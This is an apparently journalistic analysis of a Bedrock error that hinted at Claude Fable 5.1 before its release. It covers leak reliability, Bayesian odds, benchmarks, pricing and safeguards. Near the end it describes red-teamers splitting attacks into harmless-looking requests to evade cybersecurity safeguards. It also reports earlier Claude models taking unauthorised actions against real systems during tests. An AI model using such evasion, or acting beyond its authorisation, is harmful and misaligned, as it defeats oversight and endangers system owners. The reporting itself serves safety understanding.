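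Vaguer errors make problems harder for customers to diagnose. Fuentes's 400 error for Fable 5 identified the data-retention setting as the cause, and a customer could fix it with two API calls. For the same model, Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, showed one user only a generic message that it was unable to reach the model provider, according to the support thread *Bedrock – Fable 5*. Cursor's support then told the user that Fable 5 was not yet available through Bedrock, although Amazon had offered it there since launch day. Support also ruled out the user's data-retention setup as the cause.

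This drawback mainly concerns models that customers can already buy. Amazon could keep its detailed errors for those and return the invalid-ID error only for unannounced ones. This wouldn't hurt ordinary customers, who cannot use an unannounced model anyway, but for those with early access, an error in their account settings would look like a typo in the ID.

Preventing this kind of leak may not be worth the trouble. Someone who learns a model's name gets no closer to using the model, whereas a username is half of a login. Anthropic mainly loses control over when the model is announced, which is more a commercial problem for Anthropic than a security problem for Amazon.

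### What has to be in place before a launch

Amazon does not publish its internal procedure for launching a model on Bedrock. The best available evidence is Fable 5.1's model card, a documentation page that lists what customers can use. One feature on the card is dated 4 September, so AWS has edited it since the launch, and it shows only approximately what was ready on 1 September.

| Part | Details for Fable 5.1 |
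|---|---|
| Model IDs | `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1`, and the same ID with the prefix `us.` or `global.` |
| Routing between regions | Worldwide routing from 33 regions, and routing within a geographical group from eight |
| Marketplace entry | A product ID in AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for other companies' software |
| Data retention | The account must choose a mode called `aws_review` |
| Fallback models | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
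| Terms and limits | A licence agreement, prices and quotas |

Each of these has to be linked to the model. Amazon has to specify where a request may be routed from each starting region. The marketplace product has to exist because Bedrock starts a subscription when an account first uses the model. The retention check depends on which mode the model requires.

When Fable 5.1 refuses a request, the response can include a credit that the customer redeems by sending the same request to one of the two Opus fallback models. Amazon then charges a lower rate for the part of the conversation it has already stored. To apply that rate, Bedrock has to recognise both the model that refused and the model that takes over.

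Anthropic had also made Fable 5.1 a Covered Model, a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access. AWS says these rules apply wherever Anthropic offers the model, so Amazon also needed to have its part in place by launch day.

If engineers added all of this in the final minutes before launch, any mistake would affect paying customers in dozens of regions. Adding it earlier lets them send test requests through the same system that customers will use. During that period, the name is on record but customers cannot use the model. The marketplace entry could exist just as early, but its ID, `prod-lt3y75wunrtv4`, is a meaningless string that reveals nothing, while the model ID is readable and easy to guess.

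Bedrock also needs a way to keep customers from using an unannounced model during this period. Until October 2025, customers had to request access to models. Since then, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, an account with the right permissions has had access to all of Bedrock's models by default. An unannounced model therefore needs its own block, which could produce an error that a made-up model name would not trigger. This is an inference from the policy change, as AWS does not describe such a block.

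Two dates suggest how early the preparations can begin. AWS's document history has two entries for Claude Sonnet 4.5's arrival, dated 25 and 29 September 2025. Anthropic released the model on the 29th, so someone may have prepared the announcement four days early or entered a wrong date. The record for Fable 5 on bedrock-mantle gave a creation date eight days before launch, though someone probably typed it in by hand. Both dates are weak evidence, but they are consistent with a name appearing on Bedrock a day before release.

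### The 404 for the suspended Fable 5

Anthropic's own API had already returned a 404 for a model that existed. While Fable 5 was suspended in June, some Claude Code users got a 404 with the error type `not_found_error`. *Error* (claudehowto, 2026), a post about two of their bug reports, quotes the message: "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." The message ended with a link to an Anthropic page about access to Fable and Mythos.

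"Not found" was misleading because Anthropic still had the model and had only switched it off. Someone who saw only the status code could have concluded that Fable 5 had never existed or had been permanently removed. claudehowto advised readers to check the wording of their own error, because a 404 with different text might have a different cause.

This closely parallels the interpretation that the Fable 5.1 error pointed to a real but withheld model. The main difference is that Fable 5 was already public, so Anthropic could name it in the message and tell users what to do instead. A company would want to reveal as little as possible about an unannounced model. The Fable 5 error shows that a 404 can conceal a real model, but it came from Anthropic's servers, and Amazon's engineers may have designed Bedrock's errors differently.

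### Rival explanations for the Fable 5.1 error

RuntimeWire favored the explanation that Bedrock had an entry for Fable 5.1 that was still closed to customers. The model's release about 26 hours after the post fits this well. Requests for GPT-5.6 Luna, a launched model that Amazon had not opened to Classmethod's account, returned a 401 or a 403, which is some evidence against it. But Bedrock may block unannounced models at a different step from launched ones, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.

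Claude Mythos 5 would have made a useful comparison, because AWS offered it to only a small group of customers. If a request for Mythos 5 from an ordinary account had also returned a 404, the case for a closed Fable 5.1 entry would have been much stronger. A 403 would have been harder to interpret, because Amazon had no reason to hide a model it had announced.

The entry might instead have been a placeholder or an internal test. Engineers can reserve a name long before they need it, or set up a model for testing with no release date in mind. An outsider would probably see the same 404 in either case, and more requests that day could not have distinguished these cases from a launch in progress. Repeating the request over several weeks might have helped by showing whether the 404 was new. Anthropic did release a model under this exact name, so an abandoned test is no longer plausible. But the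 entry could still have been weeks old on 31 August, in which case the 404 was good evidence that the model existed but poor evidence that its release was near.

A rule that matches a name pattern would weaken RuntimeWire's interpretation more. Bedrock might first check whether an ID looks like a Claude model, with a known family and a version number, and only then search for the model. An ID such as `anthropic.claude-banana-7` would fail the first check and return a 400. Fable 5.1 would pass it, fail the search and return a 404, whether or not Anthropic had ever built the model. The format check that AWS documents is too loose to produce this difference, but Bedrock may have other checks.

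Amazon might also have been changing how Bedrock handles errors. If it was replacing the 400 error for invalid model IDs with a 404 a few servers at a time, two requests sent a minute apart could have reached different versions of the software. A tester who sent each ID only once could have mistaken this for a difference between the IDs. AWS's document history lists no such change up to 24 August 2026, but that is only mild evidence against one, because the history covers the user guide and Amazon can change an error without updating the guide.

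Finally, the requests may have differed in something other than the model name. The endpoint matters most, because bedrock-mantle appears to return a 404 for any model it does not have. The model card lists Fable 5.1 on that endpoint in only one region, a western US region for government customers. So bedrock-mantle may still return a 404 for Fable 5.1 in other regions.

Still, it would have been strange to send the Fable 5.1 request to bedrock-mantle and the made-up IDs to bedrock-runtime. The natural method is to reuse the same few lines of code and change only the ID, which keeps the endpoint, region and account the same. On 15 August, AWS had also begun to recommend bedrock-runtime for new applications throughout its user guide, so a tester who followed the latest guide would have used that endpoint for every request.

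A difference between accounts is a less convincing explanation. The account problems that Fuentes and Classmethod had with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 did not produce a 404 on bedrock-runtime. The exception is a 2025 case in which Classmethod got a 404 from an account that had not submitted Anthropic's use-case form. But even if the tester's account also lacked the form, a 400 for the made-up Anthropic IDs from that same account would mean that Bedrock treated Fable 5.1 differently before checking for the form. That would again suggest either a record of the model or a rule that matched its name.

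### Which requests would have separated them

The most useful control, a request sent only for comparison, would have named another Fable version that Anthropic was not about to release. If requests for Fable 5.3 and Fable 6 had also returned a 404, the 404 for Fable 5.1 would have been very weak evidence of an unannounced model. If both had returned the invalid-ID error, a rule that accepts any plausible Fable version would have been a very unlikely explanation for the 404.

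Fable 5.2 would have been a poor choice, because Anthropic released a model with that name later in the year and could already have had it on record. Fable 5.3 and Fable 6 carry some of the same risk, so including a version that nobody would plan, such as Fable 5.93, would have been sensible. The table gives the expected results on bedrock-runtime, except where the explanation involves another endpoint.

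| Explanation | Fable 5.3 and Fable 6 | Another useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Real entry closed to customers | 400 | Mythos 5 from an ordinary account, which might also return a 404 |
| Placeholder or internal test | 400 | Fable 5.1 over several weeks, with a 404 long before any launch |
| Rule that matches a name pattern | 404 | Fable 5.93, which would also return a 404 |
| Change in error handling | 400 or 404, depending on the server | Each ID several times in turn, with varying errors for the same ID |
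| Different endpoint or region | 404 if sent the same way as Fable 5.1 | A made-up ID sent the same way, which would also return a 404 |

Sending all of these would have taken a few minutes, apart from the requests spread over several weeks. There is no sign that synthwavedd sent them. Someone had compared Fable 5.1 with some made-up Anthropic IDs, but which ones is unknown. If one was another Fable version, the comparison already answered the most serious objection, but if all were obvious nonsense, the error could still have come from a rule that matches plausible names.

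Anyone with a Bedrock account can still run part of this test by requesting a version of Fable that does not exist. A 400 error would be evidence against a pattern rule, provided Amazon has not changed its error handling since August.

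## How often such signs have been right

Between February 2025 and the Fable 5.1 error, people read at least nine other technical signs as news about a Claude model. Five proved correct within about a week. Two more pointed to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released 16 days after the first sign and 10 days after the second. Claude Sonnet 5 came out five months after the sign that pointed to it, and a supposed withdrawal of Fable 5 turned out to be a fault.

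| Sign appeared | Where | How people read it | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Text on the Bedrock website | Claude 3.7 Sonnet would come out around 26 February | Released on 24 February | A few days at most |
| 31 January or 1 February 2026 | Log and error code from Google's Vertex AI | Claude Sonnet 5 would come out around 3 February | Released on 30 June | About 150 days |
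| Early February 2026 | Error code from Vertex AI | Claude Opus 4.6 was on Google's servers | Released on 5 February | 5 days at most |
| 16 April 2026 | Model list on Vertex AI | Claude Opus 4.7 was about to come out | Released on 16 April | Same day |
| Early June 2026 | Listings on model trackers | Claude Fable 5 was coming | Released on 9 June | 8 days at most |
| By 25 June 2026 | Bedrock's documentation | The suspended Fable 5 would return | Returned on 1 July | 6 days |
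| 8 July 2026 | Model menu in the code editor Cursor | "Honeycomb" was the next Opus model | Opus 5 released on 24 July | 16 days |
| 14 July 2026 | Reported model ID on Vertex AI | Opus 5 was coming | Released on 24 July | 10 days |
| 17 July 2026 | Claude's model menus | Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 | A fault that lasted 30 minutes | Never came true |

Only the two Vertex AI error codes came from the kind of comparison made on Bedrock. One of the models they pointed to came out within days, and the other took months.

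### The error codes from Vertex AI

Over the weekend of 31 January 2026, a screenshot of an error log from Vertex AI, Google's equivalent of Bedrock, spread on X. The log contained the ID `claude-sonnet-5@20260203`, for a model Anthropic had not announced. The developer Ben Taleb Jr. then ran a script that requested various model IDs from Google's servers. Intelligibberish's *Claude Sonnet 5 'Fennec' Spotted in Vertex AI Logs* (2026) reported that requests for the made-up ID `claude-sonnet-99` returned a 404 error, while requests for `claude-sonnet-5` and `claude-opus-4.6` returned a 403.

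We know more about this test than about the one on Bedrock because the made-up ID is public. That ID, Sonnet 99, was a sensible choice because, like Fable 5.93, it looks like a real name but is one nobody would plan. The codes were also easier to interpret, since a 403 usually confirms that something exists.

The reported ID for Opus 4.6 has a dot between the version numbers, while Google's ID for Opus 4.5, `claude-opus-4-5@20251101`, had a hyphen. Intelligibberish may have written the ID loosely. If the script did send the dot, Google returned a 403 for a name that did not quite match the usual format, which makes the test harder to interpret.

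Google made Opus 4.6 available on 5 February, the day Intelligibberish published its article, and later added Sonnet 4.6 to the same announcement (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Announcing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Vertex AI*). Sonnet 5 came out on the morning of 30 June (Willison, 2026, *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*). The script had therefore received the same code for a model that was days from release and for one whose name Anthropic would not use for another five months.

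Anthropic may have released the model behind the `claude-sonnet-5` ID as Sonnet 4.6. If so, only the name in the sign was wrong. That is a guess, but a plausible one. A reader in early February who expected some new Claude model that week would have been correct.

Much of the error about timing came from the ID's last eight digits, which form the date 3 February 2026. In an article published the day after that date, *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch*, Çıtak (2026) wrote that the model might launch on 3 February. Earlier IDs gave little reason to read the digits as a launch date. The date in Sonnet 4.5's ID was its release date, but the one in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ID was five days before its release. Opus 4.5's ID contained 1 November 2025, and Intelligibberish put that model's release about ten weeks before 5 February, which means late November.

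People also disagreed about which error counted as a sign. CometAPI's *Claude Sonnet 5 set to launch this week* (2026) reported that developers were getting 404 errors for Sonnet 5 IDs and called this a pattern that "historically appears shortly before a model is publicly enabled", but listed no earlier cases. In Taleb's test, requesting a model that did not exist returned a 404. If 403 and 404 errors both count as evidence of a coming release, almost any failed request would count.

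The rumours that accompanied the ID were less accurate. One was that Sonnet 5 would cost half as much as Opus 4.5, but the prices given, $7.50 and $75 per million output tokens, would be a 90% reduction. Sonnet 5 launched at $10, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Intelligibberish had called the error codes the strongest evidence and dismissed most of the rest as noise. That was reasonable, but the codes could show only that Google's servers treated the name differently, not when the model would launch.

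### Signs in text, lists and menus

The sign for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far more informative because it was a finished product description. Tibor Blaho, an X user who regularly finds details of unreleased AI models, found it on the Bedrock website. It named the model and described its main new feature, "extended thinking", which let the model work through a problem step by step before answering. TestingCatalog (2025), a site that reports on unreleased AI products, expected the announcement at an Amazon event on 26 February. The model came out two days earlier, on 24 February (Epoch AI, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*).

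A few days earlier, another leak had suggested that the next model would be Claude 4, as BGR's *Claude AI is getting a major upgrade this week* (2025) recalled on the morning of the release. That leak was right that an upgrade was close but wrong about its name. The Bedrock text included the correct name, 3.7, because someone had already written the page for customers, whereas an error code would not have revealed the name.

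For Opus 4.7, the sign appeared on the day of the release. gentic.news' *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 Model Spotted on Google Vertex AI* (2026), an AI-generated article dated 16 April, described the model as unannounced but already listed by Google. The listing may have been Google's part of the launch going live slightly early. The release was also not much of a surprise, since traders had put the chance of it happening on exactly 16 April at 46% the day before, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence*.

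In early June, Fable 5 appeared in model trackers, which list new model names. Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026), a betting question on a site that uses play money, cited those listings as the reason for the speculation. Anthropic released the model on 9 June.

The next sign came by 25 June, when Bedrock's documentation showed Fable 5 as active again after its suspension. Anthropic's *Newsroom* confirms that the model returned on 1 July. The return depended on the US government, which did not lift its controls until 30 June. Whoever changed the documentation could have known that the talks were going well, but probably not when they would end. By 30 June, Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) had also reported, citing a source, that Fable 5 was on track to return soon.

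On 8 July, a model called Claude Honeycomb EAP appeared in Cursor's model menu and disappeared within hours. Valletta Software, in *Claude Opus 5 Next Week?* (2026), took this more seriously than the other rumours because the screenshot showed a real product. The menu listed a context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once) of one million tokens. Opus 5 launched with that size, and a rumour of three million proved wrong, as Jessie noted in *Claude Opus 5 Released* (2026).

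Before Opus 5 was released, EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, considered Honeycomb a plausible next Opus but warned that it might become Opus 4.9 or something else. It added that leaks of Claude names had often been right that a model was in testing but wrong about its public name, launch date or price. Reports of an Opus 5 ID on Vertex AI followed on 14 July. Google Cloud gives the release date as 24 July, so a prediction of release within seven days of those reports would have been three days off.

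On 17 July, a fault removed Fable 5 from Claude's model menus for 30 minutes. Many subscribers thought Anthropic had withdrawn the model two days before its own deadline.

### Why the list overstates reliability

Five out of nine within about a week is a good record, but these nine are not a fair sample, because people remember and retell the leaks that came true. A script like Taleb's can request unannounced names repeatedly, and if every name returns the usual error, there is nothing to post. If one response differs and no release follows, the post may get attention for a week, but then people have no reason to link to it again.

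Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose 40 signs appear in a year and 10 come true. If people still remember nine of the successes a year later, but only three of the 30 failures, a list drawn from memory will contain 12 signs and suggest a success rate of 75%, when the actual rate was 25%.

Publishers make the track record harder to judge by updating the pages that turned out right. RuntimeWire rewrote its Fable 5.1 article after the launch, TestingCatalog put Anthropic's announcement at the top of its story about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and EvoLink turned its page of Opus 5 rumours into a guide to the released model. CometAPI's article on Sonnet 5 still describes the launch as happening "this week".

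Searching for old cases has the same bias. Signs of Opus 5 are easy to search for because the release has a name and a date. If Anthropic abandons a model, there is no release to prompt anyone to look for earlier signs of it. The Sonnet 5 failure is easy to find mainly because many outlets covered the leak and a model with that name eventually appeared.

The same problem affects the reputations of individual leakers. BGR saw no reason to doubt the Claude 3.7 Sonnet text, partly because Blaho had been accurate before. He was right again, but to judge his record we would need all his predictions, including the ones nobody wrote about.

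No well-known error revealed Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 before they came out later in 2026. The cloud services may have hidden the names better, or nobody may have tested the names at the right time.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for Bedrock. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic will release a particular model within a week, and that a test would produce the telling 404 in 80% of the weeks that end in a release and in 5% of other weeks.

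Out of 1,000 such weeks, 100 would end in a release, and the 404 would appear in 80 of them. It would also appear in 45 of the other 900. That makes 125 weeks with a 404, of which 80 end in a release, or 64%. As a formula:

P(release given 404) = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.080 ÷ 0.125 = 64%

Now suppose the 404 appears in 20% of the other weeks instead of 5%. The number of false alarms rises from 45 to 180, and the chance of a release falls to less than half of what it was:

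P(release given 404) = 0.080 ÷ (0.080 + 0.180) = 31%

Seeing the 404 multiplies the odds of a release by the ratio of two rates: how often the 404 appears before a release and how often it appears at other times. If those rates are 80% and 5%, the 404 is 16 times as likely before a release, and odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9. If they are 80% and 20%, it is only four times as likely, and the same starting odds become 4 to 9. The 404 is still evidence of a release in the second case, but the release remains less likely than not.

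The starting figure of 10% is reasonable for an ordinary week. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after 12 weeks, and one week in 12 is about 8%.

The result of the first calculation depends little on the 80% figure. AI Radar, a site that summarises AWS announcements, gives 25 June as Sonnet 5's launch date on Bedrock, five days before AWS announced it. AWS's document history has a similar gap of four days for Sonnet 4.5. These dates may be clerical errors, but suppose that names do go on record five days early. If a release is equally likely on each of the next seven days, a test today would detect it five times out of seven, or 71% of the time. Using 71% instead of 80% lowers the result only from 64% to 61%.

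### Whether 5% or 20% is closer

The rate of false alarms depends largely on how long a name stays on record before the model comes out. Sonnet 5 gives a rough idea of the possible range. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and Sonnet 5 about 39 weeks later. A sign that Sonnet 5 was imminent would have been a false alarm in all but the last of those weeks, or 38 weeks in total.

The published test covers only the beginning of February, so it doesn't show how long Google's servers kept returning the 403. If they returned it until the release, the false alarm lasted about 20 of those 38 weeks, or 53%. If Google removed the record within a week, the false alarm lasted one week, or about 3%. With the other numbers unchanged, a false alarm rate of 53% would leave the chance of a release at 14%, barely above the starting estimate, while a rate of 3% would raise it to 75%.

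Amazon seems to add names a few days early, which supports the 5% figure, but the Vertex AI cases support 20% or more. A pattern-matching rule on Bedrock, which nobody has ruled out, would be even worse, because the 404 would then appear every week and mean nothing. For a single test on a single day, 20% seems the safer assumption.

If the same ID had returned the invalid-ID error a few days before 31 August, 5% would have been a fair estimate. Without that earlier result, a reader had little reason to estimate more than 31% from the error alone.

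### What traders expected

By late August, 10% was probably too low as a starting point for Fable 5.1. Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events, had a contract that would pay a dollar if Anthropic released a new Mythos-class model to the public before 1 November. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reported that the contract's price was 89 cents before the announcement, which implies a probability of roughly 89%. Fable 5.1 then settled the contract as a yes. No price is available for 31 August, so we cannot tell whether the Bedrock error moved the market.

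An 89% chance over the roughly nine weeks from 31 August to the end of October works out at about 22% a week, if the chance is the same each week. Starting from 22%, the 404 would raise the probability of a release within a week to 82% with the lower false-alarm rate and to 53% with the higher one. This calculation may count the error twice, though, because some of the traders who set the 89-cent price may already have seen synthwavedd's post.

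The rival exchange Polymarket had a contract with an earlier deadline, 9 September. Orrery's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 9, 2026?* shows the contract at 45 cents on 21 August. But nobody had ever traded it, and the best offers to buy and sell were 47 cents apart, so that price is almost no evidence of what people expected.

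## What Anthropic released on 1 September and what the error left unsaid

On 31 August, the error as RuntimeWire interpreted it was evidence of a model's name, the company behind it and preparation on one cloud service, all of which proved correct the next day. It did not show what the model could do, what it would cost, who could use it or how safe it was. The number 5.1 suggested a modest update, which turned out to be roughly right for some kinds of work but not for others.

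### One model in two versions

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The reported error concerned only Fable 5.1. As in June, the two products were the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, they have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

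TechSpot reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on its API, in the Claude desktop app and on cloud platforms. AWS customers could use it through Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. An error from Bedrock could not have shown any of the other ways to access the model.

*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Constantin, 2026) described two access programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic said it had built the life sciences programme with the US government, and only that programme covered Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic wrote that the cybersecurity programme would include the model "in the near future". Until then, companies on the Claude Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes.

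### What the benchmarks measured

Anthropic's main coding figure came from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The tasks include computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, compared with 42.0% for Fable 5 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks that scientists wrote from their own research workflows. The model gets an instruction in ordinary language, and hidden tests check the files it produces. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, up from 24.7% for Fable 5, which is equivalent to about 20 more tasks.

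| Test | Type of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work on the command line | 55.8% | 42.0% | 52.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | 52.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 31.4 | 17.1 | 26.9 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Engineering projects lasting many hours (scored from 0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
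| CursorBench 3.2.0 | Coding tasks typical of Cursor's users | 73.4% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes to actively maintained software | 81.2% | 80% | 79.2% |
| HealthBench Professional | Health care | 62.1% | 63.3% | 59.8% |

TechSpot cautioned that the Terminal-Bench results were Anthropic's own. Anthropic's figures for the older models are close to the scores already on the public leaderboards, which makes its figure for the new model more believable. On the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, for example, Fable 5 scores 21.4% and Opus 5 scores 30.0%. Cursor ran CursorBench itself and found a gain of only 2.9 points over Fable 5, so the improvement depends heavily on the kind of work.

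Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over the cheaper Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is also uncertain. The standard error, a measure of how far chance might move a score, is 1.6 to 2 points for each model, so the lead could easily be luck. The gain over Fable 5 on the science tasks is far too large to be luck.

Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower than Fable 5 on FrontierCode, a coding test that checks whether a model's changes are good enough to merge into a project without human edits. Its best score on the extended version was 63.6%, compared with 64.9% for Fable 5. Its score peaked at medium effort because at higher settings it made more small, unrequested changes, such as editing a documentation page. The test counts any change outside the task as a failure, even a helpful one.

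### Why Mythos 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5.1

The two products have the same weights, so the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 must come from the safeguards or from chance. The gap equals three or four of the 66 tasks. Chance is possible but not very likely, since the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference.

The safeguards are the more natural explanation, because Fable 5.1's classifiers, like Fable 5's, pass flagged requests to older models. Anthropic tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 handling flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handling those on biology and AI research. A benchmark that includes computational biology could easily set off a classifier during harmless work, and Fable 5.1 would then lose marks on a task the underlying model could do. There was a similar gap between Fable 5, which scored 42%, and Mythos 5, which scored 45%.

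For most customers, 55.8% is therefore the relevant score. The model scored 60.9% with looser safeguards, but few people could use it that way.

### The price of rereading

Anthropic kept Fable 5's rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens.

A cache matters most to an agent, a model that works through a long task in many steps. At each step, the agent's program resends the instructions, the code and the record of earlier work to the model. The service can store the text it has already processed, which is called a cache write, and reuse it later, which is called a cache read. A cache read costs much less than processing the same text again.

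Suppose a long job involves 20 million tokens of cache reads, 1 million tokens of new input and 0.2 million tokens of output. Leaving out cache writes, the bill changes as follows:

| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 20 million | $20 | $5 |
| New input | 1 million | $10 | $10 |
| Output | 0.2 million | $10 | $10 |
| Total | | $40 | $25 |

The saving is 75% of the share of the old bill that went on cache reads. That share was half in this example, so the saving is 37.5%. Someone who asks one short question has no cache reads and saves nothing. Anthropic estimated savings of about 25% for typical work and up to 45% for work that relies heavily on agents, which implies that cache reads made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a heavy agent user's.

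Cache writes reduce the saving slightly because their price did not change. They cost $12.50 per million tokens for a cache that lasts five minutes and $20 for one that lasts an hour, according to TechSpot. If all the new input in the example went into a five-minute cache, at $12.50 instead of $10, the total would fall from $42.50 to $27.50, a saving of 35%.

The model also tends to use fewer tokens for the same work. Cursor found that, at maximum effort, a task on its benchmark cost a little over half as much with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5.

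July's rumours had been more informative about the release than the Bedrock error. They were right about the unchanged price and the emphasis on long tasks, but missed the cheaper cache reads.

### Looser safeguards for cybersecurity

Fable 5's users had complained most about the classifiers blocking harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported Anthropic's claim that medical and biology questions would set off 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

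The biology figure may not describe anything new. Anthropic had given the same 85% for its 7 August update to Fable 5, and it released Fable 5.1 with the biology safeguards already on Fable 5. The comparison is probably with Fable 5 as it was in June.

The cybersecurity change is easier to identify. Anthropic now lets all users ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form of software that programmers write. It still blocks the same work on compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have only that version while defenders usually have the source. Allowing the work on source code is a notable policy change because prompts for finding vulnerabilities had led to Fable 5's suspension in June.

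Two systems enforce the cybersecurity rules. A probe examines the model's internal activity during every request and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block the request. Anthropic expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but more than with Opus 5.

AWS warns Bedrock customers that Fable 5.1 refuses requests at "materially higher" rates than previous Claude models. AWS and Anthropic are probably making different comparisons, which would explain why this warning seems to contradict Anthropic's claim. Anthropic compared the model with Fable 5 at launch, while AWS's wording also covers the Opus and Sonnet models, which have narrower restrictions.

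### Who can keep customers' data

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to let Amazon share their inputs and outputs with Anthropic. For Fable 5.1, AWS requires them to opt in to review by AWS for abuse checks. A company that chose Bedrock to keep its data with Amazon would probably prefer the Fable 5.1 terms, although it still has to accept monitoring. The required setting may have been different on launch day.

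Anthropic also announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it built with AWS and planned to start offering in the autumn. Eligible customers would keep the monitoring data in a cloud environment they control, while Anthropic's misuse detection continued to run. Axios reported that Anthropic told business customers this could protect them as effectively as a policy of keeping no data. This was a large change from June, when Anthropic had treated data retention as a necessary condition for models this capable.

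Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were also the first new Claude models to put an invisible watermark in their text. When several words would fit equally well, the watermark slightly influences which one the model picks, and software can detect the resulting pattern. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the EU AI Act and offered the detection tool to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups. A positive result shows that Claude wrote or processed a text, but text that tests negative was not necessarily written by a person.

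### Testing before the release

Anthropic ran most of the safety tests itself, but several outside organisations tested Fable 5.1 too. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, looked at whether the model could automate AI research. The others tried to get past the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

| Tester | Work | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Three research and reasoning tests over 10 business days, plus information from Anthropic | Probably more capable than public models, but unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks |
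| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, with 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working attack, and useful answers to two questions |

Trajectory Labs came closest to succeeding. Its testers split attacks into small, harmless-looking requests that never revealed the target or the purpose to Fable 5.1. In four sessions they produced a working attack, but a second, weaker model had to supply the crucial steps. Anthropic expected that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which is plausible, but the test didn't show it.

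Over the summer, before these tests took place, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that earlier Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations and added containment and monitoring before resuming them, according to TechSpot.

The system card gives the length of some tests but no calendar dates. METR's testing lasted ten business days and ended before the release, so METR must have had access to the model by 18 August, at least 13 days before synthwavedd's post.

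By the time the name leaked, people outside Anthropic had probably already collected evidence about the model's risks, but none of it was public. Anthropic had published a company-wide risk report in August, which covered its models as of 15 July and discussed two unreleased models, neither of which was Fable 5.1. The system card came out with the model on 1 September, so anyone who learned the name from Bedrock had to wait about a day for safety evidence.

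That wait can be much longer, as it was for Claude Sonnet 5. If a developer abandons a model after its name leaks, a system card may never appear. Anthropic had no plans to release the two models in its August report, for instance. Outsiders can learn from a leaked name that a powerful model exists well before they can judge it.

### What Anthropic found about misuse

Anthropic tested how Fable 5.1 responds to harmful requests without the classifiers that protect the public version. On single requests sent through the API, the model avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. It scored lower than Opus 5, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 often refused the main request but then gave practical details while trying to reduce the harm. Both Fable models scored about 99.5% with the standard instructions that Anthropic adds in the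 Claude app.

The decline was larger in longer conversations. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, highlighted the results for biological weapons. The share of conversations in which the model behaved safely throughout fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1 on the API, and from 92% to 89% in the Claude app. For requests about tracking and surveillance, it fell from 96% to 73%. Because the public version has a separate biology classifier, the biological weapons results do not mean that a quarter of such attempts would succeed, but safety depends more on that classifier than it did with Fable 5.

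Anthropic concluded that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, because the model produced few original ideas and made errors that only a specialist would catch.

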